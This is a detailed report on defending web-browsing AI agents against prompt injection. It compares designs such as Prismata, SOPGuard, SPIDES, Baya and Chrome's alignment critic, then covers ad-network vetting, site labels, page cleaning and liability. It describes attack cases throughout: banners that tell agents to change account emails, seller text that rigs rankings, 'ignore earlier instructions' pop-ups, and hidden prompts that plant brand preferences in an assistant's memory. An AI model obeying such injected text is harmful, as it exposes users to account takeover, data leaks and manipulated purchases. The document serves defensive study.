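Training and filters make a model less likely to obey an injected instruction. The designers of the systems below assume that the model will sometimes obey one anyway, so they use ordinary code to restrict what it can do next. They follow the principle of least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access and actions its current task needs.

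Independent tests of filters support their assumption. Wang and colleagues, who measured data leaks in Atlas, tried five detectors on 500 pages with planted instructions and 500 clean ones. WARD, the classifier trained on injections aimed at itself, missed at most 2% of the injections on any kind of page but flagged 26% to 47% of the clean pages. BrowseSafe, another detector for browser agents, missed 41% to 64% of the injections.

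Two attacks on Alice, who asked her agent to order the best-reviewed bow tie, help compare the designs. In one, a banner advertisement contains an instruction to change the email address on her shop account, which could let the attacker take over the account. In the other, a seller's description contains an instruction to rank that seller's bow tie first. Changing the email address has nothing to do with the order, but the second attack only has to influence a choice the agent must make anyway.

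### Planning before reading

In 2023, Willison proposed splitting an assistant into two models. One plans and uses tools but never sees outside content, and the other reads outside content but has no tools. Google DeepMind's CaMeL design builds on this idea. As Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, a model turns the user's request into a program before the system reads any outside content. Ordinary software then runs the program and keeps outside content in variables, where it can't add new steps.

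Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob the minutes of the last meeting. The program finds the minutes, looks up Bob's address in the contacts and sends the email. An attacker has added a line to the minutes telling assistants to send them to a different address. The software still sends the minutes, including the added line, to the address in the contacts because no step in the program looks for an address in the minutes.

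This works well when each tool has a clear meaning. A command to send an email names the recipient, the subject and the text, so code can check them. A web agent's command may be just "click element 101". Villa and Tan point out that the same click could complete a purchase, reply to a review or open an advertisement, depending on the page. Finding out what the click does requires reading the page, which may contain the attacker's text. Planning in advance is also hard because many buttons appear only after earlier clicks.

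The computer-use version of CaMeL, described earlier, ran into this problem when it clicked a deceptive banner without departing from its plan.

### Prismata and the bow tie

Villa and Tan designed Prismata, published in July 2026, to work on existing websites without help from the sites' developers. It sits between the browser and the agent and edits the agent's copy of each page.

A page's code is a tree of nested elements. The root contains the whole page and branches into sections, smaller sections and finally individual buttons and sentences. Prismata finds every element the agent could click or fill in and traces its critical path, the chain of elements from the root to that element. The path to the "add to cart" button might run through the main part of the page and the product panel. It doesn't include the reviews, which are on a different branch.

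For each of these elements, a language model receives only Alice's request and the critical path, and decides whether the task needs the element. Villa and Tan call this check the action gate. It should allow "add to cart" and refuse the link to account settings. The banner isn't on the critical path, so the model never receives its text and the banner can't influence the decision about account settings.

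Some buttons do have outside text on their path. For example, a reply button may sit inside a block of code that includes a reviewer's chosen name, which could be written to work as an instruction to the action gate. Prismata therefore has another check, based on a security model that K. J. Biba published in 1977. Biba's rule, "no read down, no write up", means that a trusted process may not read less trusted data, and a less trusted process may not change more trusted data.

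To apply the rule, a language model works down the path from the root and gives each element one of the four author labels (developer, seller, user or outside company). The model sees the element it is labelling and those above it, but nothing inside it. Each label is final, and nothing inside an element can receive a more trusted label than the element has. For example, if the model reaches a box that the site's code calls "review-card", it labels the box as user content. Everything inside then gets the same label without the model reading it, so the reviewer's name can't change the result.

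A separate model receives only Alice's request and decides whose content the task requires. It should keep the reviews and the seller's description and remove the advertisements. The agent may then read the content that remains but not click on it.

Prismata combines the two checks in one formula:

cap(*e*, task) = min(cap_gate(*e*, task), cap_Biba(*e*, task))

Here *e* is an element and "cap" is what the agent may do with it. The lowest value is nothing, followed by reading and then clicking or typing. Taking the minimum means that the stricter result applies, so an attacker has to fool both checks. On Alice's page, the formula should give these results:

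| Element | Action gate | Biba check | Agent may |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Add to cart" button | Click | Click | Click |
| Link to account settings | Read | Click | Read |
| Reply button in a review, if the reviewer's name fools the gate | Click | Read | Read |
| Banner advertisement | Read | Nothing | Do nothing |

Ordinary code enforces these results. It deletes the banner from the agent's copy of the page and removes the numbers the agent would need to click the settings link or the reply button. The code also checks each command the agent sends against the same list before passing it to the browser. Even if a malicious review leads the agent to try to change Alice's email address, the agent has no working link to the settings page.

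### Prismata's survey and test results

Prismata's protection is weakest where outside text lies on a critical path and no heading or label before it shows who wrote it. Villa and Tan looked for such cases in saved copies of popular pages and in recorded browsing sessions. They describe a sample of more than 1,500 sites in their introduction, but list 2,832 domains for the popular pages alone in their method section.

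Only 1.2% of the outside content in this survey, or 1,086 pieces, contained anything an agent could click or fill in. In all but 94 of these, the site's code signalled outside content before the clickable part began. Those 94 are about 0.1% of all the outside content. Villa and Tan reduce the number to 15, or 0.017%, by excluding ordinary links. They reason that following a link within a well-built site changes nothing, and that links to other sites are outside the scope of cross-site prompting. But an advertiser's whole aim may be to get the agent to visit another site. Language models did the labelling in this survey, so some of the counts may be wrong.

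They then tested Prismata on WebArena, a set of imitation websites, with an agent running on GPT-5.4-mini. They attacked the agent with three kinds of pop-up and counted an attack as successful if the agent interacted with the planted content.

| Pop-up | Attack succeeded, without and with Prismata | User's task completed, without and with Prismata |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 29.9%, 26.6% |
| Offer of a shortcut | 63.9%, 2.1% | 11.2%, 24.4% |
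| False message that the task is complete | 92.5%, 0.0% | 2.3%, 24.8% |
| Command to ignore earlier instructions | 100.0%, 0.0% | 0.0%, 19.9% |

The average attack success rate fell from 85.5% to 0.7%. When Villa and Tan adapted the attacks to Prismata and tried them on 20 tasks, success rates that had been between 65% and 100% fell to zero. The email-address test described earlier is closest to the banner attack on Alice, but it is weaker evidence because the attack almost never worked on the undefended agent.

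Without an attack, the share of tasks completed fell by 3.3 percentage points, or about one in nine of the tasks the agent would otherwise have finished. Overcautious labels probably explain some of this loss. A security expert labelled 20 pages by hand for comparison with six models, taking about an hour per page. GPT-5.4-nano blocked about 17% of the elements the expert would have kept, although the expert would have kept 98.7% of the elements it allowed.

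Prismata also makes the agent slower and more expensive to run because it consults a language model about so many paths. In matched runs of 20 tasks, model fees rose from $1.11 to $1.62, even though Prismata reused earlier labels when a site repeated its layout. The total time taken by model requests rose from about 1,650 to 4,130 seconds. Some requests ran at the same time, so the user's wait would have grown by less. Prismata works only on text and doesn't protect an agent that relies on screenshots.

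### Following data from site to site

Prismata controls which parts of a page an agent can use. Wang and colleagues' SOPGuard controls where the agent can write what it has read. They added it to BrowserOS to extend the same-origin policy to agents.

SOPGuard labels everything the agent reads with the origin of the page it came from. If the agent writes a summary of text from two sites, the summary carries both labels. Before the agent types anything into a page, SOPGuard compares the text's labels with the page's origin. If any label differs, SOPGuard pauses the agent and asks the user for approval. For example, a user who wants to send a friend on Discord a delivery address from a shop's site can approve the transfer.

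In Wang and colleagues' tests, SOPGuard reduced unauthorised transfers to zero. Tasks took 2.07% to 5.79% longer, with no statistically significant change in how many the agent completed. Ordinary code compares the labels, but the agent's model determines which earlier data a new text is based on. GPT-5.4's answers closely matched those of human reviewers, scoring at least 0.955 out of 1, but a mistake could still let private data through unlabelled.

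Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SPIDES*, argue that a website's origin is the wrong thing to check. In one test, a direct message on a social network contained an instruction for the agent to copy the user's private recovery email address into their public profile. Both pages belonged to the same site, so SOPGuard never asked for approval, and the attack succeeded in all 25 runs. In another test, the user had a harmless request, to compare a discount on one site with the usual price on another. SOPGuard interrupted all 25 runs because the agent had to type the product's name into a different site.

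Their own design, SPIDES, uses information-flow control: it tracks who wrote each piece of data and who may receive it. The user keeps a list of trusted websites. The operators of those sites mark which parts of each page come from outsiders and which are private, and SPIDES treats everything from other sites as untrusted. On a page selling earphones, the agent receives the product's name and price, but gets placeholders instead of a customer's review and the user's saved card number.

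The agent can pass a placeholder to a second model, which has no tools and returns its answer as another placeholder. The agent can also open a placeholder, but this restricts what it can do afterwards:

- **Actions that could use the user's account**, such as clicking a button on a trusted site, need the user's approval if untrusted content may have influenced them.
- **Actions that only send data**, such as typing into a field without submitting it, need approval if untrusted content may have influenced them and the receiving site isn't authorised to have the data.

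Zverev and colleagues tested SPIDES on 28 imitation websites with 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks. Sixteen of the attacks came from third-party frames like those that hold advertisements. To simulate the worst case, the test software replaced the model's response with the actions the attacker wanted whenever an injected command reached the model. No attack got past SPIDES, while between 53.2% and 73.2% got past SOPGuard, depending on the model.

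SPIDES completed between 67.1% and 86.1% of the ordinary tasks. The highest rate was with GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with about 91% for an agent without a defence. Claude Opus 5.5 did better with SPIDES than without it, partly because the placeholders hid login details that had triggered its provider's safety filter. Model fees roughly doubled, from $0.17–$0.66 per task to $0.37–$1.42. SPIDES requested an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task, compared with 0.22 for SOPGuard.

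SPIDES is hard to adopt because website operators would have to label their pages. Zverev and colleagues compare this to the labels sites already provide for screen readers, but many sites do that poorly. Prismata avoids the problem by having a model guess who wrote what, though it may guess wrong.

Even when outside text is hidden from the planning model, attackers can still mislead it if answers to questions about that text come back unchecked. Zverev and colleagues also tested Untrusted Content Masking, a design that hides outside text but lets a second model return simple answers, such as a number or a choice from a fixed list. It blocked every injected command, but attacks that used false data instead, as in agent data injection, succeeded in 43.3% to 63.3% of trials. The test included only six such attacks.

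### Writing the program first

Chow and colleagues applied CaMeL's approach to websites by removing the ambiguous clicks. Before their agent, Baya, can use a website, someone has to write and document functions for that site, such as searching for products or adding an item to the cart. Many of these functions use the site's own programming interface, and others operate its buttons through a fixed script.

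When a user makes a request, a model with access to this list but not to the live site writes a Python program and tests it on made-up data. Separate software then runs the program on the real site. The program can contain choices, such as trying another colour if one is sold out, but live content can't add new choices or actions. If the program fails, the model receives an error message without any text from the site's pages and can revise the program up to three times.

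Baya completed 77.8% of 581 ordinary tasks on WebArena. A conventional agent with the same functions completed 66.7%, and one with only a browser completed 55.1%. Security measures rarely improve an agent's performance, but Baya may have done better because writing a complete program leaves less room for error than choosing each step separately. With two of the three models, however, the conventional agent with the same functions did better on the shop's administration pages.

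None of the 84 attacks in Meta's WASP benchmark affected Baya's actions. The conventional agents began to follow the attacker's instructions in 16.2% of trials when they had the same functions as Baya, and in 25.5% when they had only a browser. They completed the attacker's goal in at most 5.6% of trials in any setting. Baya took 327 seconds and cost $0.70 per task, compared with 87 seconds and $0.34 for the conventional agent with the same functions.

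These figures don't include the work of writing the functions. GitLab, one of the sites in the test, has 1,028 operations in its programming interface, some with incomplete documentation. The test's discussion forum has only 16, enough for about a third of its tasks, so the researchers had to script the rest. Baya is also unsuitable for requests in which outside content determines the next step, such as reading an email from the boss and following whatever instructions it contains.

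### What Chrome enforces

Google has built some of these ideas into Chrome. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a separate model, the User Alignment Critic, that checks each action the agent proposes. The critic receives the user's goal and a description of the action but no unfiltered text from web pages, so an injection can't reach it directly. If the action doesn't serve the user's goal, the critic rejects it and the agent has to make a new plan.

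Chrome also limits which websites the agent can use during a task. The design has a list of origins that the agent may read and a shorter list of origins where it may also click and type. Frames from unlisted origins should never reach the model. The component that decides which origins are relevant has no access to page content. Chrome restricts web addresses that the model writes to known public ones, which makes it harder for an attacker to hide stolen data in them.

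In December 2025, Parker wrote that Chrome's first version tracked only the list of origins where the agent could click and type. This may explain why Roesner and Kohlbrenner found in early 2026 that Chrome's agent read frames from other origins. In August 2026, Berschadski's *Future Mode Part 2* again described limits on the origins an agent can use, but didn't mention whether Chrome now hides unrelated frames from the model. Neither post gives an attack success rate.

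Chrome also asks the user to confirm certain steps. The agent needs approval to open any site on a fixed list of sensitive sites, such as banks and medical services, and to sign in with a saved password, which the model never sees. Parker writes that the agent "will try to pause" before purchases, payments and messages, which suggests that a model has to recognise these steps. Berschadski says more firmly that Chrome enforces human approval before any high-stakes action.

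A model that checks for risky steps can miss an unusual way to get the same result. For example, Zenity got Atlas to order a tablet through Amazon's own assistant.

### The banner and the listing

The designs differ considerably in how they would handle the two attacks on Alice:

| Design | Banner: change the account's email address | Listing: rank this bow tie first |
|---|---|---|
| Prismata | Removes the banner and disables the settings link | Allows it, because the agent needs the description and may buy any bow tie |
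| SOPGuard | Misses it if the banner's text is part of the shop's own page | Misses it, because everything happens on one site |
| SPIDES | Hides the banner, and asks Alice before any later click in the shop if the agent opens it | Asks Alice before the purchase if the agent has read the description |
| Baya | Has no step in its program that changes the address | Depends on how the program chooses |
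| Chrome | The critic should reject the change | The critic has no reason to object, but Alice should have to confirm the purchase |

Most of the designs stop the banner attack because Alice's request largely shows which actions her agent needs. Ordering a bow tie requires a search, a cart and a payment, but no change to her email address. Software can work this out from the request alone, without reading anything an attacker wrote. The resulting limit on the agent's actions holds however persuasive the banner is, provided the software identifies each button correctly.

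Alice wants the agent to find the best bow tie by reading text written by sellers and customers, so that text has to influence its choice. A rule that removed all of this influence would prevent the agent from doing its job. Least privilege can limit the agent to buying one bow tie, but it can't ensure that the agent chooses it for a good reason.

Villa and Tan acknowledge this limit and leave attacks that stay within the task to the model's own reasoning, which attackers can fool. Chow and colleagues also acknowledge it, and exclude what they call outcome manipulation, such as a seller tricking an agent into buying a counterfeit. StakeBench's purchase attacks worked best within the category the user had asked for, where these defences help least.

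SPIDES at least asks Alice before it buys anything, but it got its perfect score partly because Zverev and colleagues assumed a user who always recognises an unsafe request. In tests with false data, they had GPT-5.6 Sol judge whether the attacker's text had influenced an action, and refused approval if it had. Alice would probably notice a request to change her email address, but, as in the AP2 shopping test, she would have little reason to refuse a product that looked reasonable.

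The boundary between the two kinds of attack also depends on the task. If a shop owner asks an agent to answer customers' reviews, the agent needs the reply button, so it could obey a review that asks for private information in the reply without taking any action outside the task. Villa and Tan accept that some tasks need all kinds of outside content and full use of the page, and suggest that future systems hand such work to a separate agent with little access to anything else.

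A designer can still reduce a seller's influence by replacing a model's judgement with a program's calculation. If Alice wants the bow tie with the highest average rating, Baya can write a program that compares the ratings, and an instruction in a seller's description has no effect because no model reads it. Only 1.8% of the programs in Chow and colleagues' tests used a language model while running, though benchmark tasks tend to be more precise than real requests. A dishonest seller could still buy fake five-star ratings, and if Alice asked for a bow tie that would suit a summer wedding, a model would have to read the descriptions.

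For either request, a spending limit like those in payment mandates would still cap Alice's loss.

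## What can ad networks, websites and app operators do before a model reads the content?

Restricting an agent limits what an injected instruction can do after the model reads it, but companies that handle the text earlier may be able to keep the instruction from reaching the model. An ad network can inspect an advertisement before it runs, a website's operator knows which parts of a page its own staff wrote, and an application operator decides what goes into the prompt.

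### Checking the advertiser and the advertisement

Large ad networks verify who their advertisers are. Google clarified in *Updates to policy information related to Circumventing systems* (2025) that giving false information during verification breaks its rules. OpenAI requires intermediaries to check that each advertiser legally exists, isn't under sanctions and complies with OpenAI's policies before submitting a campaign.

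These checks make it harder for a banned advertiser to return under another name, but they do little against a genuine company that wants a better recommendation. Microsoft found more than 50 different hidden prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, all behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. Clicking one sent the user's assistant an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. The buttons weren't advertisements, but a company willing to use one could easily pass an identity check.

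Networks and specialist security firms also scan advertisements. HUMAN Security analyses the behaviour of creatives and landing pages to find malicious code and cloaking. The Media Trust's *Ad Assurance* offers continuous scanning from more than 100,000 device and user profiles, and Google's *Prevent malware in ad content* covers automatic redirects and infected landing pages. These checks are designed to find harmful code and scams, not injected sentences.

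HUMAN Security, The Media Trust, GeoEdge, Confiant, Boltive, Google Ads and IAB Tech Lab don't appear to have published any rule or test for advertising text aimed at models. Some of them may scan for it privately, since publishing a test would help attackers evade it. The closest rule, which Google Ads introduced in 2021, bans invisible characters that add nothing for users and images altered to hide forbidden content (Search Engine Roundtable, *New Google Ads Evasive Ad Content Policy*, 2021). An injection written in ordinary visible words would comply with it. OpenAI restricts advertisements that imitate ChatGPT's appearance or voice, which might cover text posing as a system message, but the restriction is meant to prevent ads from misleading people.

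To scan an advertisement for injections, an ad network would have to check it in the forms that agents read. The network could load the advertisement in a browser, collect the visible text, the image descriptions and any words inside pictures, and run them through an injection classifier. It could also give a test agent a harmless task on a page with and without the advertisement and compare the agent's actions. The second method could catch AdInject's false close button, which contains no command for a classifier to find, but it costs more and the result applies only to the models tested.

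Landing pages need the same treatment. Google has searched the public web for known injection patterns, and an ad network could similarly search its advertisers' pages. OpenAI refuses to run an advertisement if its systems can't review the landing page. If the reviewer is a language model, the network also has to protect it from injections like the one on the "military glasses" page. The network should reject any page containing text that tells the reviewer the page has already passed.

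### Scanning again after approval

An advertiser can replace an ad's content after approval, so scanning it once isn't enough. OpenAI says it keeps monitoring ads through user reports, automated metrics and quality checks, and can pause an ad while it investigates.

Repeated scans help an ad network catch an advertiser who shows the harmful version only occasionally. If that version appears at random in one of every 100 page views, ten scans have about a 10% chance of finding it, and 300 scans have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300). But if the advertiser's server shows the injection only to agents, a scanner that looks like a person will never receive it, so the network also needs scanners that look like agents.

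An attacker may have trouble singling out agents. Digiday reports that the latest AI browsers are indistinguishable from human visitors in website logs. This also makes it hard for networks to protect agents by withholding advertisements from them. Adalytics found that networks have served advertisements even to bots that openly identified themselves as bots.

Scanning has not ended ordinary malicious advertising either. According to Help Net Security's *That attractive online ad might be a malware trap*, incidents rose 42% in 2025. The figure comes from The Media Trust, which sells scanning, and better detection may explain part of the rise.

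OpenAI's *Ad Tools Terms* (2026) cover optional tools that use AI to generate advertisements from an advertiser's materials, including its website, and can adapt them to the user's conversation. The final wording may therefore not exist when the network reviews the campaign. No such attack is known, but if a shoe company's website contains customer reviews, an injection in a review could also reach the model that writes the company's advertisements. The company would be responsible for the result under the terms.

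### Records of who sold the space

The advertising industry already keeps detailed records of where ad space comes from. It created them to stop a different fraud, in which a seller passes off space on an obscure site as space on a well-known one. IAB Tech Lab's *Supply Chain Transparency* (2020) explains how the records fit together.

A newspaper posts an ads.txt file on its website, listing the companies allowed to sell its ad space. An exchange publishes sellers.json, which identifies the sellers and intermediaries it works with. Each offer of ad space includes a SupplyChain object, which lists every company paid for selling that space. Before the shoe company's buying platform bids, it can check that the exchange is on the newspaper's list and look up every intermediary. Google's *Declare authorized sellers* describes how offers can be filtered out when a seller is unauthorised or the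 chain is incomplete.

IAB Tech Lab's technology chief, quoted by AdExchanger, said these records document "a chain of custody for an impression" (one showing of an advertisement). They cover the space, which passes from the newspaper to the advertiser, but not the creative, which travels the other way. An advertisement could therefore still contain an injection even if every company in the chain were genuine and authorised.

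Two later standards identify the companies on the buying side:

| Record | What it identifies | What it reveals about the creative's text |
|---|---|---|
| ads.txt | Companies allowed to sell a site's ad space | Nothing |
| sellers.json | Sellers and intermediaries behind an exchange's accounts | Nothing |
| SupplyChain object | Everyone paid for selling one ad view | Nothing |
| buyers.json | Buyers that an advertising system represents | Nothing |
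| DemandChain object | The companies involved in buying one ad view | Nothing |

IAB Europe says buyers.json and DemandChain should help publishers and selling platforms trace malicious advertisements to their source. Index Exchange's *Combatting Malvertising with Buyers.json and DemandChain* calls that search a "goose chase" without them. They would help a network cut off an advertiser after someone had found its injection, but they wouldn't help anyone find the injection.

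The Desk (2026) reports that IAB Tech Lab planned new trust and provenance signals for 2026. Such a signal would help against injections only if it covered the advertisement's content. For example, a network could sign a code calculated from the approved text and images, and a browser could reject an advertisement that no longer matched the code. This would stop an advertiser from swapping the text after review, but not from getting an injection through review.

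### Labels on the tools a website offers

A website can offer agents a more structured way to use it than its ordinary pages. WebMCP (Web Model Context Protocol) lets a site define functions, such as a product search, that an agent in the browser can call. It was still in a public trial when Chrome for Developers (2026) published security guidance for websites on 9 June.

Suppose the shop where Alice wants a bow tie offers two tools, one that returns customer reviews and one that adds an item to the cart. The guidance describes two labels:

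- **`untrustedContentHint`** marks a tool whose output includes users' posts or data from outside. The shop should put it on the review tool.
- **`readOnlyHint`** marks a tool that changes nothing. It also belongs on the review tool, but not on the cart tool, so the agent can tell which action might need Alice's approval.

The untrusted label applies to a tool's whole output. If one tool returned the price, the seller's description and the reviews together, the shop would have to mark the price as untrusted too. With separate tools, the shop can label only the description and reviews, so the agent can distinguish them from the price.

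The shop can also limit which websites have access to its tools. By default, a frame from another origin can't see or use them, but the shop can allow specific origins with the `exposedTo` setting. An advertisement in its own frame therefore can't call the cart tool unless the shop allows its origin, though a script that an advertiser runs directly in the shop's page still could. Chrome for Developers advises caution even with tools that only read data, because a list of favourite products can reveal a good deal about a user.

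The restriction also applies only to code. If a review contains an instruction to add an expensive bow tie to the cart and Alice's agent follows it, the agent makes the call itself, which it is allowed to do. The untrusted label is meant for this situation, but it doesn't block anything, so it doesn't protect an agent that ignores it. Chrome for Developers' guidance for agent developers recommends telling the model what the label means and applying spotlighting to the marked output. The guidance lists recognition of the label as a "deterministic" protection, meaning one that works the same way every time, but an instruction to a model isn't deterministic. A developer could enforce the label in code, for instance by requiring Alice's approval for any tool that changes something once the agent has read untrusted output.

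The site also chooses its own labels, so a dishonest shop could mark a purchasing tool as read-only. It could also put an injection in a tool's description, which the agent reads before it calls any tool. Chrome for Developers recommends at most 500 characters for a description and 1,500 for an output, mainly so that sites don't exceed agents' own limits. Agents should reject output that is too long, but a harmful instruction can easily fit in 500 characters. The labels are most useful when an honest site wants to warn agents about other people's text.

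### Marking advertisements and comments

Most pages have no WebMCP tools, so marking outside text in the page's code would be a more general approach. Websites can already mark individual links as sponsored or user-generated for search engines. A fuller standard would mark whole blocks of outside text, so that an agent could tell where the newspaper's article ends and a reader's comment begins. SPIDES depends on such marks.

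The website itself has to mark the block, because an attacker would leave the mark out. It also has to stop text inside the block from closing it early. Agents shouldn't treat unmarked text as safe, because then every comment on a site that doesn't use the mark would look trustworthy.

Advertisers may resist marks that make their messages easier to skip, as a related dispute over labels suggests. PPC Land reports that the Interactive Advertising Bureau, a trade body, issued a voluntary framework in August 2026 for disclosing the use of AI in making advertisements. It cites a New York University study in which disclosure cut the click-through rate by 31.5% to argue against labelling every such advertisement. The study measured people's reactions to how an advertisement was made, so it can't be used to predict the effect of a mark for agents. But advertisers who lose clicks when they disclose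 more have a reason to disclose as little as they can.

### Cleaning a page before retrieval

An application operator doesn't have to wait for websites to agree on marks. It can keep advertising away from the model, as OpenAI says it does in ChatGPT by running advertisements on separate systems. An operator that collects web pages for retrieval can clean them first, and the order of the steps matters:

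1. Load the page in a browser with no user logged in, and wait for its scripts to finish, since some injections are assembled late.
2. Remove advertising frames and other known ad elements, using lists like those in ad blockers.
3. Remove text that a person couldn't see because it is too small, transparent or off-screen, along with code comments and invisible characters.
4. Record who wrote each remaining part.
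5. Convert the result to plain text and divide it into passages.

Converting the page first would discard the styling clues that help to reveal hidden text.

Cleaning will still miss visible injections, and a filter that relies on origins will leave in any third-party text that the browser attributes to the site. Cleaning the page's code also doesn't remove instructions in screenshots, like those Brave used against Comet.

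Cleaning can also remove text the user needs. Shops often put sizes and return policies behind tabs that stay hidden until clicked. Attackers sometimes hide instructions in image descriptions, but blind users need those descriptions to learn what a picture shows. Even an advertisement may contain the answer, for example if the cheapest waterproof shoes are in a sponsored listing. The operator can reduce this loss by storing the removed text separately and letting the agent request it, under the same restrictions as other untrusted content.

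Publishers lose money if agents block advertisements. Suppose a newspaper has a million page views a month, with three advertisements on each page at $20 per thousand views. Advertisers pay $60,000 a month, before intermediaries take their share. If agents account for 5% of the page views and block every advertisement, that falls by $3,000. The advertisers might not miss those views, since they wanted people to see the advertisements. Digiday quotes a warning that agents posing as people could erode advertisers' trust, which could cost publishers more than the blocked views.

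When the user is watching the browser, the operator can leave the advertisement on the screen and omit it only from the model's copy of the page. The website still earns its money, and the advertiser reaches a person. If nobody is watching, the advertiser pays for an advertisement that neither a person nor a model saw.

### Keeping a record of each passage

Text that survives cleaning should carry its provenance with it. For the running assistant described earlier, the operator might keep these records:

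| Passage | Author | Route | Permitted use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test of ten pairs of shoes | Review site's staff | Page fetched from the site | Compare shoes and quote the results |
| Praise for one brand | Unknown reader | Comment on the same page | Report as a reader's opinion |
| Offer for a pair of shoes | Advertiser | Ad network's feed | Display as sponsored, but don't use in the comparison |

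Ordinary code has to enforce the last column, for instance by leaving the offer out of the prompt for the comparison, because a model that only sees the word "advertiser" beside a passage may ignore that label. Summaries need records too. If the assistant summarises the test and the comment together, the summary should count as partly written by an unknown reader.

These records also help after an attack. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) warns that an agent with a memory can keep acting on false information long after the original source is gone. If each memory is stored with its source, the operator can find and delete any that came from a malicious advertisement.

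The operator also needs a log of what the model read and did. An advertisement chosen by auction may never appear on that page again, so the log should include its text as well as its address. Chrome for Developers suggests watching for unusual behaviour, such as a sudden jump in the number of tokens an agent uses. However, the logs will contain users' private data, and the Frontier Model Forum considers monitoring agents without harming privacy an unsolved problem.

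### Who is responsible

In its brief of 3 June 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, divides responsibility for the security of agents among five groups, including developers, deployers and users. Developers should defend their models against prompt injection and help others add protections. Deployers, which include application operators, should restrict access, check inputs and outputs, and keep logs where appropriate. Users decide what permissions to give an agent, and need enough information to do so safely.

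The Forum says much less about the other two groups. It defines tool providers but gives them no specific duties, and says only that third parties such as merchants and host websites may be able to detect what an agent is authorised to do. It doesn't mention ad intermediaries. It suggests that standards for websites to declare content intended for AI "may be necessary", but a malicious site could make that declaration just as easily.

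For now, contracts assign much of the responsibility. OpenAI's advertising terms forbid "harmful code" and attempts to get round safety measures. An injected sentence isn't code, though it might count as such an attempt. OpenAI's terms for outside apps have a broader rule that an app and its responses must not pose a security threat to users, which would cover an injection more clearly. An operator that buys offers or product data could go further by forbidding text written to direct a model and requiring the supplier to name each author, remove injected text quickly and give access to records after an incident.

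Contracts also determine which company pays for harm. OpenAI makes ad intermediaries responsible for what their advertisers do, which gives the intermediaries a financial reason to check those advertisers. Its advertising customers must cover claims that others bring against OpenAI over their advertisements. OpenAI disclaims liability for the advertisements, including security failures they cause, as far as the law allows. In its terms for merchants that supply product data, OpenAI (2026) makes the merchant responsible for that data and caps its own liability at $1,000.

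None of this settles what happens to a user who loses money. Suppose an injected offer leads the running assistant to order the wrong shoes. The advertiser wrote the instruction, the ad network approved it, and the operator pasted it into the system prompt. The user has no contract with the advertiser or the network, and the advertiser may have disappeared. The operator's terms may make the user bear the loss. According to ConductAtlas, a change to OpenAI's terms on 30 September 2026 made users liable for transactions by the autonomous agents they deploy.

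No court appears to have decided how an operator and an ad network should share a loss caused by instructions injected through an ad. The operator could argue that the network promised to vet its advertisers, and the network could argue that the operator chose to give the ad's text to a model that could make purchases. Either side would struggle to prove its case without a contract that mentions injected instructions or a log showing which text the model had read.
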